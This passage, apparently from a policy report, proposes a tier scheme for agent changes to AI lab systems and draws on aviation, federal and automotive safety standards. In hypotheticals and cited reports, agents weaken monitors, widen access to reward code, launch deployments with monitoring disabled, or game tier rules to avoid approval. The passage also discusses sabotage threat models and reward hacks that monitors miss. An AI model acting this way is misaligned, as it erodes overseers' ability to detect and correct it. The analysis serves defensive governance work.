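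Copying a file can be more serious than replacing it. If the agent had copied the weights to a public folder on the internet, the company could close the folder but couldn't recall copies that strangers had taken. The severity and reach would then depend on what those people did with the model. Reversibility depends heavily on the action, even within one kind of system, which matters when a company sets its tiers.

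### Evaluation code

A mistake in evaluation code changes what people believe about the model, not the model itself, and they may then confidently make a bad decision.

SWE-bench Verified, a well-documented example, is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects that companies used for about 18 months to compare their models. A model receives a description of a fault and the code from before it was fixed, and must write a fix that passes tests it hasn't seen. OpenAI published the set in August 2024 after engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, with three experts checking each one.

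OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because the company's o3 model had failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required specific details that a correct solution didn't need. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem description didn't specify, and another 5.1% had other flaws.

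One test, for instance, imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description didn't mention. A model that repaired the fault correctly but gave its function a different name would fail. People, not AI agents, had written these tests for their own projects, and the experts who later selected the problems had missed the flaws.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because they were suspicious. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full set. If solving those 82 requires inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the apparent slowdown in progress may have been partly due to a limit in the test.

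The benchmark also had an error in the opposite direction. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested had seen some of the problems or solutions in training, which can raise a score without any gain in skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. A reader who saw only the final percentage couldn't have known which error was larger.

The direction of an error matters especially in safety tests. If a test for dangerous abilities rejects correct answers, the model looks less dangerous than it is, and the company may release it with weaker safeguards. If a test of ordinary coding has the same fault, the company mostly loses some good publicity. OpenAI had used SWE-bench Verified for both purposes, because its framework for preparing for dangerous capabilities includes tracking coding ability.

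Fixing a test and rerunning it on saved models may take little effort, but a company can't easily redo a decision that relied on the old result. A replacement test may also be faulty. When OpenAI abandoned the old set of coding tasks, it recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* reports that an OpenAI audit later found serious problems in about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks.

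But many evaluation errors are minor. After Anthropic improved its detection of cheating in February 2026, it found three more instances in one test and lowered the published score for Opus 4.6 from 53.1% to 53.0%, a difference too small to have changed anyone's decision.

Agents already work on evaluation code. Pistillo and colleagues quote a warning, which they attribute to the Opus 4.6 system card, that teams may "rely on model assistance for tasks that affect evaluation integrity". In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the newsletter writer thezvi reproduces a comment that Anthropic had used the model to debug its own evaluation infrastructure. The comment quotes Anthropic as acknowledging that a misaligned model "could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities". This remark describes a risk, not an error that occurred, and it doesn't establish whether a person approved each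 edit. A faulty edit would still be hard to notice, because the scores that should reveal a problem with the model would come from code the model had edited.

### Safety tooling

Suppose a monitor raises too many false alarms when agents delete temporary files, and an engineer asks an agent to reduce them. The agent configures the monitor to ignore a whole storage area, which also contains the training code. Alarms fall by half, as the engineer wanted, so nobody has an obvious reason to investigate.

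The new setting may apply at once. Unless somebody tests the monitor with known bad actions, the mistake could remain until an agent does visible damage in the area it ignores. Restoring the setting is easy, but the company must then examine everything that agents did there in the meantime, which is possible only if it kept the records.

Editing a different system can also create a blind spot in a monitor. Anthropic tested a key part of its training monitor on a set of realistic reward hacks, which are ways for a model to earn a high score without doing the task properly. The monitor caught about 90% of them often enough for Anthropic to rate them as a severe issue. It missed one because the task's instructions described that behaviour as permissible. Developers sometimes write such instructions deliberately, so that a model that learns the trick in training is less likely to misbehave elsewhere.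 An edit to a prompt could therefore weaken the monitor.

A wrong setting may cause no immediate harm, but it affects everything the tool was supposed to watch or restrict. A company can reverse the setting, but not necessarily what happened while it was in force. The change also directly weakens detection.

### Access permissions

Suppose an agent's job fails because it can't write to a results folder. The researcher asks a second agent to fix this, and that agent gives all the company's agents write access to the parent folder, which also holds the reward code. The job now works, and the researcher moves on.

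A rule that gives too little access usually causes a complaint within minutes because somebody can't do their work, whereas one that gives too much causes no error message and may last until the next audit. The company can withdraw the extra permission in seconds, but it must then find out which agents used it and check every file they could have changed.

Such a mistake is as severe as the worst change the new rule permits, and it affects every agent the rule covers. The rule is easy to reverse, but the actions agents take under it may not be. The company is unlikely to notice the mistake unless it regularly compares each agent's permissions with what the agent's work requires.

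Anthropic treats permission to manage access controls as a special case. Mythos Preview works extensively as an autonomous agent within the company and uses computing resources, but it does not have this permission. The restriction is useful, but Anthropic says that limits on what the model can do are not enough to rule out any of the harmful pathways it considered.

### Changes that affect later changes

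A wrong notebook edit causes only direct damage, while an error in safety tooling or permissions also alters what later changes can do without anyone noticing.

Suppose agents take 20 harmful actions in a month and a monitor catches 90% of them, so two get through. If an edit stops the monitor from checking half of the agents' activity, the monitor checks only ten of the harmful actions and catches nine, so eleven get through. The edit doesn't make the agents take more harmful actions, but it lets nine more go uncaught, and the severity and reach of each one depend on the system it affects.

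Permissions can affect autonomy even more directly. A company may require a person to approve every change to its reward code. If an agent removes that rule by mistake, it makes one autonomous change, but all later edits by agents to the reward code may also be autonomous.

It makes sense, then, to judge a monitor or an access rule by the most consequential system it protects. Pistillo and colleagues list several incidents from 2026 in which agents at leading AI companies got around restrictions or monitoring, so these effects are not purely hypothetical.

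A system's name is only a first guide to whether changing it could weaken detection. A company with several independent monitors may lose little when one fails, and a change that makes a monitor stricter usually causes false alarms rather than missed problems. Changes to other systems can also weaken detection. Anthropic's reward-code error may have made its models' reasoning less informative, and a faulty evaluation can hide a bad model from the people who decide whether to release it.

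### The objection about notebooks

If a system's name is only a guide, being called a "notebook" may be a poor reason to put work in the lowest tier. Notebooks can be consequential in at least three ways.

A notebook may contain credentials for a more important system. An agent that can run the notebook can do whatever those credentials allow, and an agent that shares the notebook publicly may give them to strangers. A notebook may also start jobs on thousands of chips, where a small mistake in a loop could waste a lot of money or delay other people's runs.

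The third way is the hardest to guard against. Toner and colleagues list interpreting unexpected results and allocating computing resources among the typical tasks of research scientists, and much of that work can take place in a notebook. If a company relies on the chart that omits the crashed runs and uses the less reliable method in its next large training run, the same mistake could now cost an enormous amount of money. Pistillo and colleagues count approving a costly pre-training run as a consequential decision.

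The objection is correct, but it applies to sorting work by file type, not to weighting it by consequence. A change's tier should depend on what the work can reach and what relies on it. A notebook with a key to the weights store belongs with other work that can alter weights. A notebook that supplies the main evidence for a large training run is closer to evaluation code, and code that someone copies from a notebook into a pipeline should count as pipeline code.

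A company can run notebooks in an environment with no valuable credentials, no route to important systems and a limit on computing power. Most notebooks then belong in the lowest tier because the environment limits what they can do, and nobody has to inspect them one by one.

Reliance is harder to account for, because an agent may edit a notebook weeks before anyone decides to use its result. Putting every notebook in a high tier would make the tiers almost useless. A more practical rule would be to check the notebook and move the work to a higher tier when somebody proposes to base a major decision on it. That would work only if people disclosed which notebooks they had relied on, and a chart can easily end up in a presentation without its source.

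### The six kinds compared

The table applies the four tests to a typical mistake in each kind of system. The entries are judgements, and a particular change may have much larger or smaller consequences than the typical mistake in its row.

| System | Severity | Reach | Reversibility | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory notebooks | Usually low, such as a wrong chart | One researcher or team | Minutes, plus any work based on the result | Often easy to spot; no effect on noticing other errors |
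| Training pipelines | Potentially high, as a model learns the wrong behaviour | All users of the model, and possibly later models | Restoring an earlier model may take a day; retraining takes much longer | From days to never; can make a model harder to monitor |
| Model weights | Potentially high, as the wrong model runs or the right one is lost | Every program that loads the file | Minutes with a backup; impossible once outsiders have a copy | Immediate if servers check the file; code review may miss it |
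| Evaluation code | Depends on the decision that relies on the score | Every model the code tests | Tests are repeatable; decisions may not be | Can take months; may hide faults or dangerous abilities |
| Safety tooling | As high as in the systems it protects | All activity the tool covers | Setting restored in minutes; missed actions need a search | Makes later errors harder to notice |
| Access permissions | As high as the worst change the rule allows | Every person or agent the rule covers | Access withdrawn in seconds; its past use needs tracing | Excess access is quiet; may remove review of later changes |

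## Schemes for sorting systems into tiers

A wrong change can do far more harm in some kinds of system than in others. Before a company can publish figures by tier, it must decide where each tier begins and ends. It must also decide what follows from placing a system in a given tier. Aviation engineers have dealt with both questions since the 1980s and now use a standard called DO-178C.

### Software levels in aviation

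RTCA, an American standards body, published DO-178C in 2011 under the title *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*. Regulators such as the US Federal Aviation Administration accept it as a way for manufacturers to show that aircraft software is fit to fly.

Engineers assign each piece of aircraft software a level from A to E, based on the worst that could happen to the aircraft and the people on board if the software failed or misbehaved. If a fault in a program would usually be a nuisance but could in rare conditions bring the aircraft down, the program belongs at Level A. A developer can't lower the level by promising better code, because the level doesn't depend on how often the software is expected to fail.

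| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives | Of these, needing an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew that can barely cope | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: much smaller safety margins or a much busier crew, possibly with injuries | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: slightly smaller margins or a slightly busier crew | 26 | 2 |
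| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

An objective is something the developer has to show, such as that the tests cover every requirement. If an objective needs an independent check, someone other than the item's developer has to do it.

The testing objectives show how the demands grow from level to level. Suppose a program sounds an alarm when the aircraft is low and its wheels are up. Level D sets no requirement for how much of the code the tests must cover. At Level C the tests must run every statement, and a single test in which the alarm sounds will do that. At Level B they must also cover both outcomes of each decision, so the developer adds a test in which the alarm stays silent. At Level A they must also show that each condition affects the outcome by itself, which takes three tests: low with the wheels up, low with the wheels down, and high with the wheels up.

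Levels A and B differ by only two objectives, but Level A requires an independent check for 30 objectives and Level B for 18, so much of the difference between these top two levels is in who does the checking.

A tier in AI development must change what people are required to do. Putting reward code in a "critical" tier would not protect it if agents could still edit it under the same rules as a notebook. The lowest tier is useful too, because software at Level E has no objectives to meet, which leaves engineers more time for software that could kill someone.

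Independence is harder to carry over. DO-178C lets a tool replace a human checker if its check is equivalent, and an AI company might argue that its automated reviewer is such a tool. But Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they oversee. A reviewer's independence is doubtful if it is built on the same model as the agent that wrote the code, and even a different model may have learned the same mistakes.

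Research code also changes purpose far more often than flight software does. A script written on Monday for a quick experiment may be feeding a training run by Friday. An AI developer would therefore have to revisit its tiers much more often than an aircraft manufacturer would.

### Sorting actions and decisions

Of the proposals for AI research, Chan and colleagues' permission list is the closest to something a company could adopt at once. It sorts actions, such as modifying production code, starting training runs, deploying models, and accessing sensitive systems or data. For each action, the company would state how much human approval an agent needs by default and note any important exceptions. Chan and colleagues rate this as moderately to highly feasible, because a company can't run agents without deciding what they may do.

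The entries are hard to word. "Modifying production code" covers both fixing a typo in an error message and adding a new reward rule. An entry narrow enough to separate the two may be meaningless at a company with different systems, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. The list also has no ranking. An entry that lets an agent start training runs without approval is harmless if the agent can use one chip but alarming if it can use ten thousand.

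Chan and colleagues' survey of high-stakes decisions covers influence that no list of permissions would show. For example, an agent without permission to launch a training run may still have written every option the director chose from. Staff would also rate how crucial AI's part was, and a company could add the questions to the sign-off it already requires for a large run. But Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility as only low to moderate, because each company would first have to define which decisions are high-stakes, as it would for a tier scheme. They also expect that researchers may understate AI's part to protect their reputations.

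Pistillo and colleagues go further towards naming the decisions. They would have each company disclose which ones it reserves for people, and they suggest candidates for a common list:

- approving a costly pre-training run or scaling up experiments
- deploying a model, inside the company or outside it
- weakening the oversight of AI agents
- choosing a saved copy of a model as the basis for further development
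- approving, delaying or pausing work on the basis of a risk assessment
- retiring or replacing a model

This amounts to two tiers, reserved and not reserved. It meets the aviation test because a reserved decision needs a person. Pistillo and colleagues also want evidence that the person is really deciding. A company could plant flawed proposals among those agents submit and report how many its staff reject. It would also describe any reserved decision that an agent made anyway.

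Another of their examples, reserving decisions to shut down agents or training runs for humans, is more doubtful. They also observe that slow human review may push companies to let agents kill jobs themselves. A mistaken stop usually wastes computing time, while a late one may let an agent do damage for hours. It would make more sense to let agents stop jobs and other agents, and to have humans decide whether to restart them.

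None of these lists covers small edits well. An agent that sets a monitor to ignore one storage folder weakens oversight, even though nobody would hold a meeting to decide on that edit.

### Sorting agents and tasks

Pistillo and colleagues instead sort the agents, plotting automation level against permissions and resources. The second axis covers what agents can use without human approval, including computing power for experiments and access to training runs and evaluation suites. They argue that companies are moving rapidly towards high levels of both, and that the risk of losing control of AI systems is most severe there.

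The plot also treats agents as a group if they can coordinate, which is useful because a company that checked each agent's allowance separately would miss the combined total. Letting each agent use only eight chips without asking looks strict, but 500 such agents have 4,000 chips together.

But the plot is only illustrative. It has no units for permissions, and nobody has worked out how to equate write access to an evaluation suite with an amount of computing power. An agent's position on the plot also doesn't determine how consequential a particular change is, since a highly autonomous agent with wide access may work mostly on notebooks.

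In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (2026), published by the American policy research nonprofit RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues point out that research agents already have insider access to a lab's most sensitive code, data and models. Someone who compromised one of these agents could subtly influence future AI systems. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the RAND analysis treats an agent's autonomy level as one factor in how much oversight it needs. Pistillo and colleagues also cite it for the resources on the other axis of their plot: computing power, training runs and evaluation suites.

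Sarma and colleagues also introduce a taxonomy of activity relevant to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help improve themselves. Relevance to self-improvement overlaps with consequence but is not the same thing. Code that speeds up training is highly relevant to self-improvement, yet a mistake in it may only slow a run down. A misuse classifier does nothing to improve the next model, but a faulty one could let someone get dangerous help from the current model.

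*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, Epoch AI's task list, sorts work by what a researcher would call it. Companies that use the same names can compare their figures. The list includes some major decisions, such as which experiment to run next and whether to commit a large amount of computing power to a project. However, as Pistillo and colleagues note, it doesn't determine which ones are safety-critical. Adding a tier beside each name wouldn't be enough, because one name can cover work in several tiers.

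A company can partly choose how much autonomy an agent has. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* makes this point with five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. The same agent could therefore work with an observer in a notebook and with an approver in the reward code. A tier scheme would set the role people must have for each system, regardless of the agent's capabilities.

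### An early list of safety-critical details

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, an earlier paper from April 2025, came closer to naming systems. It grew out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants and has authors from institutions in China, Canada, the United States and elsewhere. It recommends that developers thoroughly understand the "safety-critical details" of how they train and test their AI systems and establish that those systems are safe. These details include training processes, the design of safeguards, and experiments that evaluate risk, which correspond closely to training pipelines, safety tooling and evaluation code.

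The paper focuses on the risk of sabotage by a misaligned agent, which could slip dangerous material into training data, falsify the results of a safety experiment, or fail to report another system's bad behaviour. It therefore recommends that developers not rely on AI systems to assess evidence about safety unless they have a compelling reason to trust them. For computing power, it recommends tools that would detect an agent starting an unauthorised training run.

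Developers should follow the paper's recommendations by the time agents automate most internal research and engineering. By the paper's definition, a lab has reached that point if giving up its agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. But the paper describes its thresholds as communication tools, not triggers for action. It also doesn't rank the safety-critical details or sort the rest of the workflow. A tier scheme would fill those gaps and could apply from the first autonomous change, long before agents do most of the work.

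### Levels that developers already use

The levels in AI companies' safety frameworks mostly sort models by capability. Chan and colleagues quote Anthropic's framework, in which one threshold depends on compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". They also quote OpenAI's, which sets its "High" level for self-improvement at a model as useful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant.

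A company may have to add stronger safeguards to a model that crosses such a threshold. But the levels apply to the whole model, so they don't distinguish between editing a notebook and editing an access rule, though the same model may do both.

Companies also sort individual actions into two groups, using AI classifiers to block agents' high-risk actions and allow the rest. Pistillo and colleagues point out that these classifiers stop only actions that someone has defined as risky, and that users can change the categories and add exceptions. OpenAI cautions that its classifier "should not be treated as a guarantee of security".

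Companies assign the largest decisions by seniority, leaving go/no-go decisions to people such as chief executives, chief scientists and the officers responsible for the company's safety framework. Anthropic has also withheld from Mythos Preview the permission to manage access controls, which in effect puts that action in its own tier. These arrangements cover only some decisions, and as of November 2026 Pistillo and colleagues still found it unclear which decisions companies would reserve for humans no matter how capable their agents became.

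### An illustrative four-tier scheme

This report combines the parts described so far into the illustrative scheme below. It isn't a published standard, and a real company would need to adapt it. A system belongs in the highest tier whose entry criterion it meets.

| Tier | Systems | Entry criterion | Approval before a change takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Private scratch work | Mistakes stay with one person or team; the environment limits computing power and has no access to higher tiers | None, but the company keeps logs |
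| 2 | Shared research code | Other people's work depends on it, but it can't alter a model that anyone will use or a result behind a major decision | Automated tests and an automated reviewer; a person reads a random sample later |
| 3 | Training pipelines and evaluation code | A change can alter what a model learns or what a test reports | One person who understands the system and didn't request the change |
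| 4 | Release weights, safety tooling and access permissions | A change can alter which model people use, what monitors notice or what agents may do | Two people, one of them from outside the team; the agent can't apply the change itself |

Release weights are those of any model that staff or customers use, or that the company is preparing to release. Copies saved during a serious training run belong in Tier 3, because later training may start from them. The weights of a tiny model that a researcher trains for an hour and throws away can stay in Tier 1.

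The criteria reflect severity, reach, reversibility and detection, but mostly concern what a system can affect, because that is easier to establish than how bad a hypothetical mistake would be.

Tiers 3 and 4 require human approval, so every autonomous change in them is either a breach of the rules or an exception the company has allowed. This makes the count much easier to interpret. In the earlier hypothetical example, autonomous changes to consequential systems rose from 10 to 200 in a quarter. Under this scheme, that rise would mean the company had broken or waived its own rule 190 more times than before.

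The scheme needs at least one standing exception. An agent may withdraw access or stop a run immediately, as long as a person reviews the action within a day. Restoring access or restarting the run requires the full approval for that tier.

Here is how ten changes would fall.

| Change by an agent | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Redraws a chart in a private notebook | 1 | One researcher uses it |
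| Runs a ten-minute experiment within a fixed computing allowance | 1 | The limit contains any waste |
| Fixes a rounding error in a charting library that four teams share | 2 | Other people's charts depend on it |
| Changes the default settings in a shared template for small experiments | 2 | It affects many experiments but no model that people will use |
| Loosens the filter that removes duplicate documents from pre-training data | 3 | It alters what the model learns |
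| Changes the reward for programs that never finish running | 3 | It alters which behaviour training reinforces |
| Changes how a coding benchmark decides that an answer is correct | 3 | It alters a score that staff rely on |
| Switches the company's internal assistant to another copy of the weights | 4 | It alters which model people use |
| Tells a monitor to ignore a storage folder | 4 | It alters what the company can notice |
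| Gives one agent permission to read a folder of old charts | 4 | It alters what an agent may do |

Most of these are easy to place, but the template could be in the wrong tier. If researchers use those small experiments to choose between two training methods for a large run, a bad default setting could lead them to choose the wrong one. The template would then meet the criterion for Tier 3. Whoever assigned the tiers would have to know how people use the results, which they can't find out from the code.

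The scheme has the opposite problem with the last change. It requires two approvals for an agent to read some old charts, even though this would harm nobody.

### How many tiers

A two-tier scheme would be the easiest to explain and would fit a list of reserved decisions. But it would have to group reward code with either access rules or charting libraries, and neither is a good match. With ten tiers, people would spend their time arguing about the nine boundaries, and a company would have more chances to place an awkward system just below one of them.

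A practical rule from aviation is to create a separate tier only where people would have to do something different. The illustrative scheme has four tiers because there are four fairly natural levels of checking: none in advance, automated checks, a check by one person, and a check by two people. A company that wanted the same approval for Tiers 3 and 4 could merge them, but it might still publish separate counts to show which systems agents were changing.

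The size of the top tiers matters more than the number of tiers. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for a person. A company under competitive pressure will want to shorten that wait. If half of all changes needed two approvals, requests like the one to read old charts would probably get reviewers into the habit of approving changes unread, and the tier would protect very little.

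### Systems, actions or decisions

One way to deal with the charts is to sort actions as well as systems. Gaining read access to a harmless folder could be in Tier 2 and gaining write access to the reward code in Tier 4, although both are edits to access rules. Sorting by action reflects consequence more accurately because it separates cases that involve the same system, such as restoring a weights file and copying it to the public internet.

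Systems are easier to sort into tiers than actions are, because a company already has a list of its code repositories, storage areas and permission settings, and can give each a tier once. There is no such list of actions, because agents keep finding new ones. An outsider could also compare how two companies treat reward code more easily than how they treat several hundred kinds of action.

Sorting decisions into tiers can't replace sorting systems or edits, since most harmful mistakes would never come up for decision. But it does cover choices that a scheme based on edits would miss. When a director approves a training run that will use a quarter of the company's chips, the only file that has to change is the one that records the approval. If an agent made that choice, a scheme based only on systems might record only a routine job launch.

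The best arrangement is probably to give every system a default tier, publish a list of actions that move a change up or down from it, and keep a separate list of reserved decisions. The list of actions has to stay short because each entry that moves a change down could put a dangerous change in a lower tier. For example, "read access only" isn't harmless if the folder holds release weights.

### Whether evaluation code belongs at the top

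In the illustrative scheme, evaluation code is in Tier 3, one tier below safety tooling. This placement is open to dispute, partly because a test for dangerous abilities is both evaluation code and safety tooling. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* lists risk-evaluation experiments alongside training processes and safeguards, and does not suggest that they matter less. Pistillo and colleagues also worry that sabotaged evaluations could leave a company unaware that its next model is misaligned.

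The main argument against moving all evaluation code to a higher tier is that most of it has nothing to do with danger. Researchers constantly write tests of coding, translation and arithmetic. If agents made 3,000 changes to evaluation code in a quarter and a second reviewer spent half an hour on each, the reviews would take 1,500 hours. That is about three people working full time, mostly on tests whose failure would at worst be embarrassing for the company.

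DO-178C sets a useful precedent by basing a tool's requirements partly on how much depends on its output. A tool that could insert an error into flight software generally has to meet stricter requirements than one that could only fail to notice an error. For software at the two highest levels, a checking tool must meet stricter requirements if the developer uses it to justify skipping other checks.

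For AI, this suggests keeping evaluation code in Tier 3 by default and moving up the few tests that could clear a model for release without much other evidence. There would be far fewer of these, so the second approval would add little work. However, a test's importance can change without anyone editing it. If a company dropped two of its three tests for dangerous chemistry, the remaining one would become much more consequential, and the company would have to remember to move it up.

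### Who may move a system down

A company has a reason to move systems to lower tiers. Work gets faster because agents need fewer approvals, and the published rate for the upper tiers may improve because awkward changes no longer count there. In aviation, a manufacturer proposes a system's level and supports it with a safety assessment, but the level needs the regulator's acceptance. No regulator has that role for an AI company's tiers.

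Moving a system to a lower tier is sometimes legitimate, for example when a company isolates its notebooks so that they can no longer reach anything important. DO-178C similarly allows software of different levels to share a computer if a partition stops one program from interfering with another, but any software that enforces the partition must meet the highest level of the programs it separates. By the same logic, the sandbox that keeps notebooks in Tier 1 belongs in Tier 4, because their placement in the low tier depends on it.

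A better model is not a good reason to move a system to a different tier. Chan and colleagues note that agents may need less oversight if they become much more reliable than people, even when they take high-stakes actions. A company that believes its own agents are that reliable can relax the approval required in Tier 3 and disclose the change, but it should keep the reward code in that tier. Readers would then see the autonomous share in Tier 3 rise and could judge whether they shared the company's confidence.

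Moving a system to a lower tier removes a human approval and so weakens the oversight of agents, a kind of change that Pistillo and colleagues would reserve for humans. The file that records each system's tier should therefore be in Tier 4. Otherwise an agent could move the reward code to a lower tier and then edit it without approval, without breaking any rule. OpenAI's agents have already launched deployments with monitoring disabled, so a company shouldn't assume that agents will leave such a file alone.

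The team that owns a system shouldn't have the final say on moving it to a lower tier, since that team gains the most from the move. A reasonable rule would require someone outside the team to approve the move, record the technical change that justifies it, and set a date to check that the change is still in place.

Moving a system up a tier should be much easier than moving it down, and any employee could be allowed to do it provisionally. The defect record that Chan and colleagues suggest could show where such moves are needed. If serious defects kept turning up in Tier 2 code after it was in use, that would be evidence that the company had put some of the code in too low a tier or that its automated checks were too weak.

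## Classifying tasks that touch more than one tier

An agent's job often spans several systems. A mixed task is one piece of agent work that touches systems in more than one tier. A company needs a rule for how to count mixed tasks and who must approve them. The first step is to decide what counts as one piece of work.

### The unit of counting

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why a small model's score on a maths test has dropped. The agent's work touches all four tiers of the illustrative scheme. It investigates in a private notebook (Tier 1), repairs a charting library that several teams share (Tier 2), corrects the script that marks the model's answers (Tier 3), and gives its own job read access to a results folder (Tier 4). It submits the changes to the library and the marking script in one pull request.

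The table shows six ways to count this invented session. A commit is a saved set of edits to shared code, and a tool call is a single command from the agent, such as one to edit a file or run a program.

| Unit | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Share in Tiers 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 300 | 90 | 9 | 1 | 2.5% |
| Tool calls that changed something | 60 | 35 | 4 | 1 | 5% |
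| Commits | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 20% |
| Pull requests | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Agent sessions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Decisions | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

In the rows for pull requests and sessions, the whole unit goes in the highest tier it touches. The two decisions counted in the last row are that the old marking rule was wrong and that the job needed more access.

Lines are a poor unit because the access rule is only one line of 400. The number of tool calls depends on the agent's habits, since one model may write a file in a single call and another in ten. Counting commits or pull requests would miss the access rule, because the agent changed it with a command rather than through the shared code.

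Sessions have no natural size. According to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI ran around 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. One company might count that as a single task and another as 10,000 sessions. Decisions are the unit closest to what matters, but logs don't mark where an agent made one, so someone has to judge. For their record of defects, Chan and colleagues suggest sampling several kinds of unit: pull requests, analyses of experimental data, and logs of how someone monitored a training run.

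The most suitable unit for an autonomy share is probably a change that takes effect in one step, such as a merged pull request, a saved access rule or a launched job. A person can approve or reject the change at that point, which determines whether it is autonomous. All of an agent's edits to one notebook in one session could count as one change, so that saving more often doesn't raise the total. Counted this way, the maths session included three changes, one each in Tiers 1, 3 and 4. The pull request is in Tier 3 only because it is assigned the higher of its two tiers, and that choice needs a justification.

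### Three rules for one refactor

A refactor is meant to reorganise code without changing what it does. Suppose an agent rewrites and renames a function that loads a model's answers from a file, and updates everything that uses it. The task changes 40 files: the library that contains the function, 38 charting scripts, and one script that grades answers on a coding benchmark. The grading script is in Tier 3, and the company's list puts the other 39 files in Tier 2.

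| Rule | Tier 2 count | Tier 3 count | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest tier | 0 | 1 | A person approves all 40 files |
| Splitting | 1 | 1 | A person approves the grading script; automated checks pass the rest |
| Sharing by size | 0.975 | 0.025 | Unclear |

If the company divides the task among tiers by number of files, the grading script counts as one fortieth of it. The company would have to complete 40 such refactors before its figures included one whole Tier 3 change. If it divided the task by lines instead, and only two of the 400 changed lines were in the grading script, it would have to complete 200 refactors. An agent could also reduce the script's share of files to one two-hundredth by reformatting another 160 files in the same task.

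Under this rule, the fractions add up to the number of tasks, and a task with 39 grading scripts counts for more than a task with one. That would be useful for estimating where agents spend their effort. But the rule measures volume instead of harm, which is also the main fault of the unweighted share. The fractions also don't work for approvals, because a person has to approve or reject a pull request as a whole.

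Under the highest-tier rule, a mixed task takes the tier of the most consequential system it affects. The grading script gets the human review it needs, but a reviewer must also check 38 charting scripts unnecessarily.

Splitting, which seems to avoid both problems, can still produce a wrong score even when the company reviews the consequential file. Suppose the new function skips blank answers, which the old one kept. A model answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 60 right. Its score used to be 60%, but the grading script now receives only 80 answers and reports 75%. The edit to the grading script only changes a function name, so a careful reviewer would approve it. The mistake is in the library, which passed the automated checks as Tier 2 code.

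### The high water mark in US federal standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) faced a similar problem with government computer systems, which usually hold several kinds of information. Under NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), known as FIPS 199, an agency rates each kind of information on three objectives: confidentiality (keeping it from people who shouldn't see it), integrity (keeping it correct) and availability (keeping it accessible). Each rating is low, moderate or high, depending on the potential harm from failing at that objective. The system's rating for each objective is the highest among the kinds of information it holds, called the "high water mark" in the standard.

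One of its examples is a power plant's control system, which holds live sensor readings and routine administrative records. The administrative records are rated low for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The sensor readings are rated high for integrity and availability, so the whole system is too. The system's confidentiality rating starts at low, but the managers raise it to moderate because a leak could also reveal how the system works. The high water mark is therefore a minimum, and people can set a rating above it if the combination is more sensitive than any of its parts.

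NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), or FIPS 200, applies the idea again to get one overall level. A system with a single high rating is a high-impact system, even if its other two ratings are low. NIST's reason is that the objectives depend on each other, so a failure in one usually affects the others. For example, someone who steals a password can then alter records or lock people out.

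This reasoning supports the highest-tier rule for the refactor, where the grading script depends on the library. It gives much less reason to keep a task whole when its parts don't affect each other. A high water mark also doesn't account for quantity, because the highest of a thousand low ratings is still low.

### Mixed criticality in cars

ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, grades safety requirements by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. When software components with different levels share a system, all of them must meet the highest level unless the developer shows "freedom from interference", meaning that a fault in one component can't make another violate its safety requirements.

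*Freedom from Interference* (2021), a white paper from TASKING, which sells software tools to carmakers, describes a control unit with 150 software components. Only 14 are relevant to safety, at ASIL B, but the other 136 would inherit that level unless the developer showed that they were separated from those 14. The components have over 1,000 connections between them, any of which might carry a fault.

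The rule is mainly meant to stop faults from spreading to more critical parts. Texas Instruments, for example, makes chips with a separate safety section that has its own voltage supply, clock and reset, so it can keep working if the rest of the chip crashes. Firewalls restrict what can reach protected parts of the chip. But Electronic Design's *Protect Software Components From Interference In ISO 26262 Systems* points out that a component can also interfere with others at the same or a lower level, so a high level doesn't prove that a component is harmless to its neighbours.

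The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, calls the two approaches "Mixed ASIL Design" and "Maximum ASIL Design". Maximum ASIL Design is often the practical choice. Analog Devices' *Freedom from Interference* explains that separation is hard to achieve within one chip, so developers usually apply a single level to the whole product.

ISO 26262 also makes the highest level the default, and a developer who wants a lower level for some components must show that they are separate. An AI company could likewise apply the rule for the highest tier involved to every mixed task, and allow a split only when someone had shown that the parts couldn't affect each other.

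### When splitting is safe

The condition for splitting follows from what a tier is supposed to measure, which is the harm a wrong change could do. For any part of a task,

tier of a part = highest tier among the systems a mistake in that part could affect

tier of the whole task = highest tier among its parts

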